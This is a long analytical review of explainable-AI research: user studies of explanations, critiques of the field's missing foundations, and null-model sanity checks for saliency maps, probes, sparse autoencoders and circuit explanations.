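The fairness result has a serious problem. Otherwise it would strongly support John-Mathews, because on this reading the version that people rated lowest led to the fairest decisions, and a company that chose by ratings would have rejected it.

Someone who treats men and women in exactly the same way will still be more accurate on one of them by luck, and luck produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Suppose a person gets each decision right with probability $p$ and makes $n$ decisions about each group. The average size of the gap is then roughly

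$$2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\pi n}} .$$

With $p = 0.6$, this comes to about 28 points for four decisions per group, 20 points for eight and 14 points for sixteen. The gaps in the study follow the same pattern and are all slightly smaller, so they are about what one would expect if no participant were biased and the charts had no effect. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and report that the differing numbers of decisions introduced no significant variability, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. They could check whether the differing numbers matter by comparing an equal number of decisions from each condition.

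Their other positive result has a similar weakness. They report that the accuracy of decisions to deny parole rose from 45% when people worked alone to 63% with the charts. But half of the candidates had reoffended, and people working alone were right about 60% of the time overall, so more than half of their denials, taken together, must have been correct. The 45% figure probably comes from averaging over individuals, some of whom denied parole rarely or never.

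People do seem to have found the explanation harder to use, and that result doesn't depend on either calculation. There is no good evidence yet on whether the explanation helped them.

### What happens across many studies

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 74 studies in which people worked with an AI. The studies differed in their tasks, models and explanations. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever did better alone, and explanations did not change this.

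Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies. Only ten had any condition in which participants found out whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, participants had no way to learn when the AI deserved trust.

When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone (95% interval from −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both explanations and feedback, the pair scored 0.30 above it (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This fits the idea that people need to check explanations against results before they can use them well.

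The evidence that feedback helps is still thin. The positive estimate rests on 24 measurements, its interval includes zero, and none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Feedback also isn't always enough. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants practice on ten apartments and showed them the true prices, but those who saw the model's weights still did worse on the strange apartment, perhaps because they had learned little about strange apartments from practicing on ordinary ones.

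The negative figure is also easy to misread because it compares the human-AI combination with whichever of the two does better alone, not with the same combination without the explanation. If an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, the combination will usually do worse than the AI alone, even if the explanation helped.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted an AI's advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Explanations and other interventions helped people do this in seven studies, made them worse at it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so we can learn little about experts from these counts. Raees and Papangelis also argue that trust ratings do not measure whether people rely on an AI appropriately, since a person who trusts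 a system highly may accept its wrong advice as well as its right advice.

Some explanations do help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts, and finds that all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between their own answer and the AI's by 12%. These explanations may work because people can check the evidence without knowing anything about the model.

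### User tests that avoid the problem

There is good evidence that a feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is any good. People reported understanding from empty explanations, data scientists were confident while missing most of the problems, and the FairAware ratings followed familiarity more than knowledge. The evidence on trust is more mixed, since people sometimes trust poor explanations less.

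John-Mathews's argument that user testing selects explanations that hide wrongdoing requires people to prefer those explanations, but most of these studies show only that preference and performance are loosely connected. A company that chose by ratings would often pick a useless explanation, but it wouldn't reliably pick the most misleading one. The claim that testing systematically favors explanations that hide wrongdoing still rests mainly on his own experiment and on companies' incentives.

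A user test avoids the problem if liking the explanation can't raise the score. The simplest way is to set a task with a known right answer and include cases where the model is wrong or unfair. The apartment experiments could show that seeing the weights made people worse at correcting a large mistake only because they included unusual apartments. A loan study could similarly mix sexist refusals with legitimate ones and ask people to tell them apart, which would be a more direct measure of what John-Mathews wanted to know than counting complaints.

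The test also needs a suitable comparison. Participants who receive an explanation usually receive the model's prediction too, and the prediction alone may account for any improvement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore reveals the prediction and the explanation in separate stages and measures decisions along the way. Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a group that gets an empty explanation, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given a reason at all. A plain statement of the model's confidence is another useful comparison. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), explanations of single predictions have not significantly improved on it.

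Many studies count it as over-reliance whenever someone accepts advice that turns out to be wrong. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman objected to this scoring in a 2023 blog post, because accepting the advice may have been sensible. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 60%, and the person can't tell which recommendations are wrong, the person should accept them all, yet one in ten of those choices would count as over-reliance. *Explanations are a Means to an End* offers a better method, which is to define the decision and the value of each outcome, work out how much an ideal user could improve by using the available information, and measure how much of that improvement real people achieve.

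Whoever runs the test still chooses the task. A bank could truthfully report that its explanations help customers predict ordinary loan decisions without testing whether they help anyone notice a sexist one. A regulator relying on that report would need to see which cases the bank tested, as well as the score.

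## Why do critics say the field lacks foundations?

In John-Mathews's loan experiment, the counterfactual explanation drew the fewest negative comments about the sexist decision but did the least to reveal the sexism, so whether it was a good explanation depended on the goal. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that most people who design explanation methods never decide what the methods should achieve. In their paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, they write that the field has "largely inverted the natural research order" by building methods first and leaving goals and tests until later. Without a stated goal, nobody can say which of two methods is better, and building more methods doesn't solve that problem.

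The critics want conferences to give researchers more credit for stating problems clearly and designing good tests, but they do not ask for a pause on new methods.

### What the two surveys found

Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024 from the three main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). They used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. They did the same for smaller sets of papers from a computer-vision conference (CVPR) and a computational-linguistics conference (ACL).

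| The paper claims to... | Main survey (617 papers) | CVPR 2025 (79) | ACL 2025 (108) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| Give a formal definition of the goal | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| Run a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Show a concrete benefit, such as finding bugs | 76% | 85% | 86% |

The researchers checked the language model by answering 25 of the questions by hand, and their answers matched the model's on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be from about 70% to 96%. Errors also matter more when definitions are rare. If no paper contained a definition but the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of them, the survey would still report definitions in 12% of papers. The model could also miss real definitions. The survey is therefore decent evidence that few papers define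 their goal, but not that the share is 11%.

The question about definitions was also stricter than Moshkovitz and colleagues' own advice. Only a *mathematical* definition of interpretability or explainability counted, but they say elsewhere that a statement in words can be enough if it makes clear what the method explains and to whom. A paper that carefully described in words how its method should help radiologists would have counted as a "no". In addition, half of the papers claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, although the critique is aimed at post-hoc methods.

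The second survey covered people who had used post-hoc explanations in a project. Of the 34 whose answers counted, 24 worked at universities and six in industry. Fifteen (44.1%) said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed they were because they matched expectations. When choosing a method, 18 people cared about ease of use or good documentation and 16 about popularity, but only ten cared about whether rigorous research supported it.

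Even so, 26 of the 34 said that the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn of selection bias, since people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. That could inflate the 26, though less obviously the 15. They also point to Kaur and colleagues' study, in which data scientists were enthusiastic about tools they misunderstood.

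These figures exclude another nine people because they used only transparent models. Three of them also said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. A transparent model is its own explanation, so they were presumably unsure whether the explanation was useful, not whether it was accurate.

### Four gaps and a checklist

Moshkovitz and colleagues sort the missing foundations into definitions, properties, evaluation and use.

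Sparse autoencoders illustrate the lack of definitions. Whoever trains one must choose a value for $\lambda$ in the earlier formula, which sets how strongly training pushes the features towards zero. Different values can produce different lists of features from the same network. Researchers hope that the features are concepts, but they have no agreed definition of a concept, so they cannot say which value of $\lambda$ is right.

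The critics think an explanation usually has to be faithful, but that faithfulness is rarely enough. Suppose a heat map laid over a mammogram correctly shows that a model relied on a particular lesion. The map is faithful but incomplete for a radiologist who had already found the lesion, because it contains nothing about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next.

Researchers often evaluate explanations by scoring properties such as stability, without checking that a better score helps anyone. Moshkovitz and colleagues would treat "more stable explanations help auditors find errors" as a hypothesis and test it with auditors. If the results supported it, researchers could use stability as a convenient proxy for usefulness in that task, though not in others. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave similar advice in 2017, which suggests that advice alone has not been enough to change how researchers evaluate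 explanations.

An explanation of a model can fall short when someone tries to act on it. For example, a company may want to stop its chatbot from producing unsafe text. An explanation might show which internal features are active when the chatbot produces such text, but not what to change, who has the authority to change it, or what else the change would break.

The paper ends with five questions for anyone who writes or reviews work on explanations:

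1. Does the paper define its goal precisely, given who will use the explanation and why?
2. Could some experiment refute its main claim?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal?
4. Does it describe a concrete real-world use?
5. Did the researchers test the method with people in the intended setting?

Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that perhaps no single paper meets all five, but they give examples of papers that meet each one.

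Their example for the first question is counterfactual explanation, where the precise goal is to find the smallest feasible change to the input that would alter the output. By this standard, the counterfactual in John-Mathews's experiment was well defined, but the feasibility requirement also excluded the applicant's sex. Moshkovitz and colleagues even call a counterfactual practically useless if it requires people to change their age or race. That is true for someone who wants the loan but not, as Leben recognises, for someone who wants to prove discrimination. A researcher using the checklist would have to say which of these people the explanation is for, but a bank could still ignore the person alleging discrimination.

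### Did machine learning ever turn to users?

John-Mathews wrote in 2021 that engineers and researchers were increasingly testing explanations on end users. This looks doubtful for machine learning, given the 11% figure. The share stayed between 9% and 11% at each of the six conference meetings in the main survey, with no sign of growth.

Other counts vary a lot. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7%, tested an explanation on people. This figure is surely too low, because they looked for such tests only in papers whose title or abstract had a word like "user" or "human" just before one like "test", "evaluation" or "interview". Their list left out "study", so they missed any abstract that announced a "user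 study" unless it also contained a listed phrase. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five tested explanations on users. For machine learning, the true share seems to be somewhere between a tenth and a fifth.

John-Mathews's evidence for the trend was weak. He cited three works, and only the one by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported large experiments. The one by Doshi-Velez and Kim was mostly a proposal. The third, by Miller and colleagues in 2017, is apparently the survey that Suh and colleagues describe, which found that none of 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI included tests on people. That finding was a reason to start testing on users, but hardly evidence that researchers were doing so.

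User testing was more common in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. Their survey left out that field's conferences. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024) drew mainly on a library that covers those conferences, because research involving users regularly appears there. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found 97 papers with user studies from five years of conferences in both fields, and noted that the two communities were developing separately. They searched only for papers with user studies, so their count doesn't measure how common such studies were in either field. But *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a book chapter from the same year as John-Mathews's paper, describes explainable AI as only "starting to embrace" human-centred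 approaches.

The turn to users probably happened mainly in human-computer interaction, while machine-learning researchers turned to experiments on the model. This weakens John-Mathews's argument as an account of academic research, because most machine-learning researchers never collect users' reactions. In the practitioner survey, respondents often chose methods because they were convenient or popular. But published papers show little about what companies test on their customers, and a bank has a reason to count complaints whether or not it publishes the results.

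### Scientific standards and audits

Experiments on the model have not satisfied the critics either. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) rated four common methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism again on new runs and slightly different data, and predictive if researchers can use it to predict how the model will behave in new conditions.

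| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts named by experts and base their output on those | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show how heavily a model weights each word | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility partly because their features depend on the data. In one case Lee and colleagues cite, researchers used chat-formatted text to find a feature for refusing requests, and it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

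They also use an invented example about translation to show why prediction matters. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor", and a researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever it does. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or it might detect men. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, both explanations fit perfectly. The explanations lead to different predictions for a sentence about a female doctor, so the researcher has to test such a sentence to tell them apart.

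The example is more convincing than the table. Lee and colleagues give no rule for assigning the ratings, and five of the twelve are "maybe". The table would therefore be hard to prove wrong, which is a problem given its subject.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want published claims to be easier for others to check. They point to two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a small network does a type of algebra. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made them hard to compare.

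Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers can post replications, criticisms and failed experiments at any time, and turn what they learn into shared guidelines. The site would also record which assumptions each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, everyone following the claim would get a warning.

They illustrate an audit with an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. The study uses activation patching. The researchers run the model on a description with the worrying symptoms replaced, copy in one component's activity from a run on the original description, and see whether the model goes back to answering "urgent". The auditors reproduce the main results and find no fault with the data. But the study measures success only by the probability of "urgent", which can mislead.

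Suppose that copying in a component raises the probability of "urgent" from 10% to 20% and the probability of "non-urgent" from 20% to 40%, because irrelevant answers become less likely. "Urgent" is now twice as probable, but the model still prefers "non-urgent" by a factor of two. The auditors therefore compare the scores $z$ that the model gives the two answers before it converts them to probabilities:

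$$\Delta \ell = z(\text{urgent}) - z(\text{non-urgent}) = \ln \frac{p(\text{urgent})}{p(\text{non-urgent})} .$$

With these numbers, $\Delta \ell$ is about −0.69 both before and after, so the component does not change the decision. In the imaginary audit, several components that had looked important have little or negative effect on $\Delta \ell$, so the study's main claim fails.

An audit like this could catch mistakes that experts already know about. It would do less to address the complaint of Moshkovitz and colleagues, because an auditor can confirm that a circuit passes every test in the guidelines without knowing what anyone needs the circuit for. Lan and colleagues have not yet gathered users for the site. They admit that researchers currently get little credit for checking other people's work, but hope that public portfolios of reviews would help. They answer the objection that the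 field is too young for standards by arguing that early drafts would at least bring disagreements into the open, and that basic techniques such as activation patching are likely to last.

### Can methods come before theory?

The main objection to this criticism is that deep learning also advanced faster than its theory, and it succeeded. Machine-learning researchers had a version of this argument in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi used an award speech to call their field "alchemy". *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant the field relied on tricks that worked well but were poorly understood. According to Synced (2017), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, objected the next day.

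In his written reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He attributed this to theorists preferring simple problems and ignoring complicated ones until they matter in practice. He also thought demanding theory first had done damage. Although neural networks worked, researchers had dropped them for over ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would settle on a solution.

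Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a possible defense of sparse autoencoders and other current explanation methods, that definitions will follow here too if researchers keep building. They argue that these methods lack a clear measure of progress, so building more of them will probably add to the confusion. Deep learning, they say, had such a measure. Researchers could check whether a new network made fewer errors on a shared test, which let them drop bad ideas without knowing why the good ones worked. The owner of a steam engine could likewise measure how much coal it burned.

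Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, agree that the field "lacks clear signals of success" and propose judging research by whether it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made. This support is less independent than it seems, because Fazl Barez also co-wrote the Lee and Lan papers and the 2026 survey of work on model internals, though not the Moshkovitz paper.

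The reply answers the deep-learning comparison, but it also weakens the critics' case for a formal definition of explanation. Deep learning made progress with a good measure and without a definition of intelligence, so explanation research may also need a good measure more urgently than a formal definition. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for both, and they want an equivalent of ImageNet, the image-recognition test that drove much of deep learning's early progress. Yet they also reject a single benchmark for every use, because a doctor and an engineer need different things. If they are right about that, progress will have to be measured on many smaller tests.

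The field already has some clear signals of whether its methods work, so the claim that it has none is too strong. InterpBench contains 86 small networks with known circuits, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right one. AxBench, a 2025 test of ways to steer language models, produced the clear but unwelcome finding that prompting or further training a model often worked better than interpretability methods did.

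Extending such tests to large models is harder. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks, including InterpBench, are too controlled to reveal much about the most capable models. Its organisers ask whether interpretability can show which models solve difficult mathematics problems robustly. Nobody planted a circuit in those models, so researchers have no known mechanism to check an explanation against. Barez and colleagues leave open whether there is an objectively correct explanation of a network's mechanism.

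## Can a method explain a network that has learned nothing?

Researchers don't know the true mechanisms inside a large model, but they can easily make a network that has learned nothing by giving it random weights. They can then check whether their method still finds a learned mechanism in this network, which is called a null model. If the method scores as well on the null model as on the real one, its score is not evidence of anything the real model learned.

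### A salmon in a scanner

The best-known check of this kind comes from neuroscience. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The scanner estimates brain activity from blood flow in each of thousands of small cubes of tissue. The usual analysis at the time identified cubes in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to track the photographs.

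The error came from running so many tests. If 10,000 cubes contain only noise, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the test, about ten will pass. A correction for multiple comparisons, such as the Bonferroni correction, removes nearly all such results.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which appeared at ICML 2026, takes its name from this study. Its simplest demonstration deliberately repeats the original mistake. The researchers gave random weights to BERT, a language model from Google, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They then tested many summaries of its internal activity for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations were statistically significant when the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.

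A correction would fix that example too, but the salmon is an imperfect analogy for a random network. The salmon's brain received no information about the photographs, so its apparent activity was due to chance, whereas a random network's internal activity does depend on the text it receives. A probe that reads sentiment from a random network may therefore be picking up real information, and correcting for multiple comparisons won't remove the result. The paper treats these as the harder cases, in which an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a random network.

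### Saliency maps

Researchers studying image models encountered this problem first. A saliency map is a feature attribution for images, and it highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several methods of making these maps by damaging the model and checking whether the maps changed.

One test replaced the weights of an image-recognition network with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back in 17 stages until nothing learned remained. The other shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network on the result. That network memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. A map that explains what a model learned about the connection between images and labels should look very different for this network than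 for one trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests. Guided Backprop, a variant that throws away negative values as it works back through the layers, failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which draws outlines without using a model.

The paper first reported that random weights made no difference to Guided Backprop. Adebayo later corrected this on the web page for the paper's code. Randomising the layers nearest the image does distort the map, although randomising those nearest the output makes no difference. But the map from a completely random network still closely resembles the original picture, so the main finding stands.

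Other methods gave a mixed result, and the reason is instructive. Some of them roughly multiply each pixel's value by its gradient:

$$E_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ and $S$ is the model's score for a class. If the image is a white digit on a black background, $x_i$ is zero everywhere except on the digit, so the map shows a digit whatever the weights are. Randomising the network did scramble which pixels counted for the decision and which against it, and a numerical comparison that included the sign picked this up almost at once. Someone looking at the picture could easily miss it. In the case of a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

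Adebayo and colleagues drew a limited conclusion. If a map stays the same when the weights change, it can't help anyone debug those weights. If an explanation of a medical model stays the same after someone shuffles the diagnoses among the CT scans, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses. Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them, since a method that drew a meaningless but completely different picture for every set of weights would also pass.

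### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model they made several random versions, including one that replaced every weight with noise of the same average size and spread. They trained a new autoencoder on each version, so the autoencoders had learned something even when the networks had not.

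A language model (Llama 3.1) read passages that strongly activated a feature and wrote a description of the feature. Llama then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. If its judgments were accurate, the feature got a high interpretability score.

For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. A control that kept the trained layers but replaced each word with fresh noise scored near chance. So the score depends on the network receiving real text, but hardly on whether it has learned anything. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model, and Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on a one-layer model in which such scores distinguished the two.

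The features from random networks are mostly detectors for a single word or part of a word. One of them responds to "Stark" in the city name Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. The automatic description of this feature was nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", which is wrong, but "the letters Stark" would have been right. The random network does contain a direction for "Stark", but that doesn't mean it learned one.

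Heap and colleagues suggest a measure that would catch this. Suppose $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ (a word or part of a word). The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is zero if the feature responds to one token, and 3 if it responds equally to eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features were becoming more abstract. In random models it stayed lower and didn't rise. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens *and* had descriptions that predicted them well.

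Entropy alone does not measure quality, because the noise control had the highest entropy. The published examples are also less clear-cut than the averages. One trained feature, which Llama described as covering economic concepts, responds mainly to the word "Development".

Why would a random network be so easy to read? One possibility is that text already has the structure that sparse autoencoders look for, since any passage involves only a few of the many things people write about. Suppose that the input to a layer is $x = Fz$, where $z$ is a long list of ingredients, nearly all of them zero, and $F$ gives the direction for each. A layer that multiplies by random weights $W$ produces

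$$Wx = (WF)z .$$

The directions have changed, but the same few components are present, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real layers do more than multiply their inputs by a matrix, and in small experiments random networks sometimes made their inputs look even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving the sparsity of the inputs or appearing to increase it matters more.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title faults the metrics instead, which is fairer, because Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found something extra in trained models. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra. Some tests also avoid this problem. A common one replaces a model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much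 worse the model gets at predicting text. That measurement is meaningless for a random model because its predictions are already very poor.

### Freezing the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the reverse control, using trained language models but preventing parts of the autoencoder from learning. In one version they fixed the encoder's weights, which determine when each feature is active, at random values. In another they fixed the decoder's directions, one per feature, at random values. In a third they let the directions change but kept them close to their random starting points.

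The headline results look bad for sparse autoencoders, because the restricted versions scored almost as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single features pick out concepts such as positive sentiment. They did as well as normal ones on an intervention test (0.73 against 0.72), in which researchers copy some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

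The third version, however, is much less random than it sounds, because training could still change its directions substantially. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so it could turn by up to about 37 degrees. That is enough for a direction that starts out unrelated to a concept to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. By comparison, two random directions in the main experiment's 2,304-dimensional activity typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

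The intervention score of 0.73 must come from this third version, because the two fully frozen ones reached only about 0.57 to 0.63. The frozen versions also explained about 60% of the variation in the activity, compared with 85% for a normal autoencoder. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. So these metrics do detect learning, but less sharply than anyone relying on them would want. The concept test looks worst, because in one setting an autoencoder with completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as a normal one. Korznikov and colleagues think that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

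They also ran the opposite kind of check, on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of them while explaining 71% of the variation. The fourth found 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well without finding the right features, even when such features exist.

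Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. They suggest that anyone with a new design should show that it clearly beats the frozen versions.

### A test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making such comparisons routine, with a test that works for any method that produces a score. It has four steps:

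1. Run the method on the real network and record its score, such as a probe's accuracy on new examples.
2. Make $B$ random versions of the network.
3. Run the whole method again on each one, including any training of probes or searching for circuits.
4. Count how many random versions score at least as well as the real network, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{B + 1} .$$

The added one counts the real network, which would be just another draw from the same distribution as the random networks if training made no difference. With $B = 20$, there would be 21 draws, and the real network would score highest one time in 21. If it beats all 20 random networks, $p = 1/21$, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one random network matches it, $p = 2/21$, or about 0.095, and the result is not significant. With $B = 100$, up to four random networks can do as well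 as the real one before $p$ goes above 0.05.

Comparing against random networks takes little compute for methods that explain an existing model, because nobody has to train the random networks. But the multiple comparisons problem from the salmon study can recur. A researcher who tests each of BERT's twelve layers separately has twelve chances of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold for each layer to about 0.004, which no layer could meet with fewer than 239 random networks.

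The researchers tried the test on three probes, with $B = 100$ each time.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer does much better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) | BERT | Accuracy is highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers do better |
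| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia, 160 million weights | Even the raw word embeddings do much better | The final layers do better |

The sentiment result is the most striking. At the usual significance threshold, it means that for every layer of BERT, at least five of the 100 random copies did as well as the trained model. Presumably this is because a random network still turns each word into its own list of numbers, so the average over a sentence retains some information about which words it contained, and words such as "awful" and "wonderful" are strong clues to sentiment. But the probes had only 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage was growing in the later layers, so a larger sample might well have shown a difference between the trained and random networks.

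The third experiment repeats one by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had argued that language models represent space. Its null model differs by randomising only the later layers and keeping the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word when it enters the model. A probe using only these embeddings got an $R^2$ of about 0.45, meaning that it accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network they were about 25 standard deviations above the random average. A gap that large rules out luck, but the improvement can still be small if the random networks all score nearly the same. Much of the model's apparent representation of space was already in its word embeddings.

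### What a failed control means

A trained network may still contain the information when a probe fails the control. A probe can read parts of speech from BERT's early and late layers, for example. But much of that information comes in with the words and remains after they pass through random layers, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that BERT's layers computed it. The relevant measure is how much information the trained network adds.

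The added amount depends on what the null model leaves intact:

| What the researcher scrambles | What survives | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | The text and the network's layout | Whether training made any difference |
| All the weights except the word embeddings | What training taught the model about single words | Whether the later layers add anything |
| The labels, such as which reviews are positive | The trained network | Whether the probe is just fitting noise |
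| The axes of the internal activity, by a random rotation | All the information, spread over different units | Whether particular units matter |

A researcher who picks the wrong row can get a meaningless failure. Rotating the activity makes no difference to an ordinary linear probe, which learns rotated weights and scores the same. All 20 rotated networks would match the real one, giving $p = 21/21 = 1$. That would be no reason to doubt the probe if the claim is only that a layer contains information about parts of speech, because that claim doesn't specify which units hold it. But the same result would refute a claim that one particular unit is the noun detector.

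One could reply that these failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers that many of the fixes so far have been statistical, such as limits on probe complexity, and that researchers have added them one method at a time. I find this convincing for saliency maps and probes, where the control was simple and came years after people started using the methods. The paper also exempts exploratory work. Someone who browses an autoencoder's features for ideas doesn't need 100 random networks for comparison, as long as they test the ideas before publishing them as findings.

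The paper calls beating random networks "a low bar". A circuit that beats them is related to what the model learned, but a second, incompatible circuit for the same behaviour may beat them too.

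## Can conflicting explanations of one network pass the same tests?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a network simple enough to check every explanation of it by hand. It has one input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, that each copy $X$. The output is "A or B", which is 1 if at least one of the copies is 1, so it always equals $X$. The network does compute something, so comparing it with random networks would not help determine which part carries $X$ to the output.

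A common test of a circuit is to switch off everything outside it, here by setting the other parts to 0, and see whether the output stays the same. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass, because each contains a part that still copies $X$. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when $X$ is 1.

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works. This rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that describes the whole network, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no other explanatory virtue that treats them alike can break the tie.

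Setting $A$ or $B$ by hand does settle the matter. The table compares the network's output with what each circuit predicts.

| Experiment | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both parts alone | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | **$X$** | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | **$X$** | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | $X$ | **0** | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set B to 0 | $X$ | $X$ | **0** | $X$ |

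The bold predictions are wrong for one of the two values of $X$. Only {A, B} gets every row right.

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence, under stated assumptions, singles it out. In this network, the interventions on $A$ and $B$ make the circuit identifiable, but the switching-off test does not, because the effect is overdetermined. This means that several causes are each enough to produce it, like two smoke detectors wired to one alarm.

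OpenAI ran a second test on the quotation-mark circuit, deleting it from the full model and checking that the model then failed. {A} passes the first test but would fail this one, because $B$ keeps the output correct after $A$ is deleted.

### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

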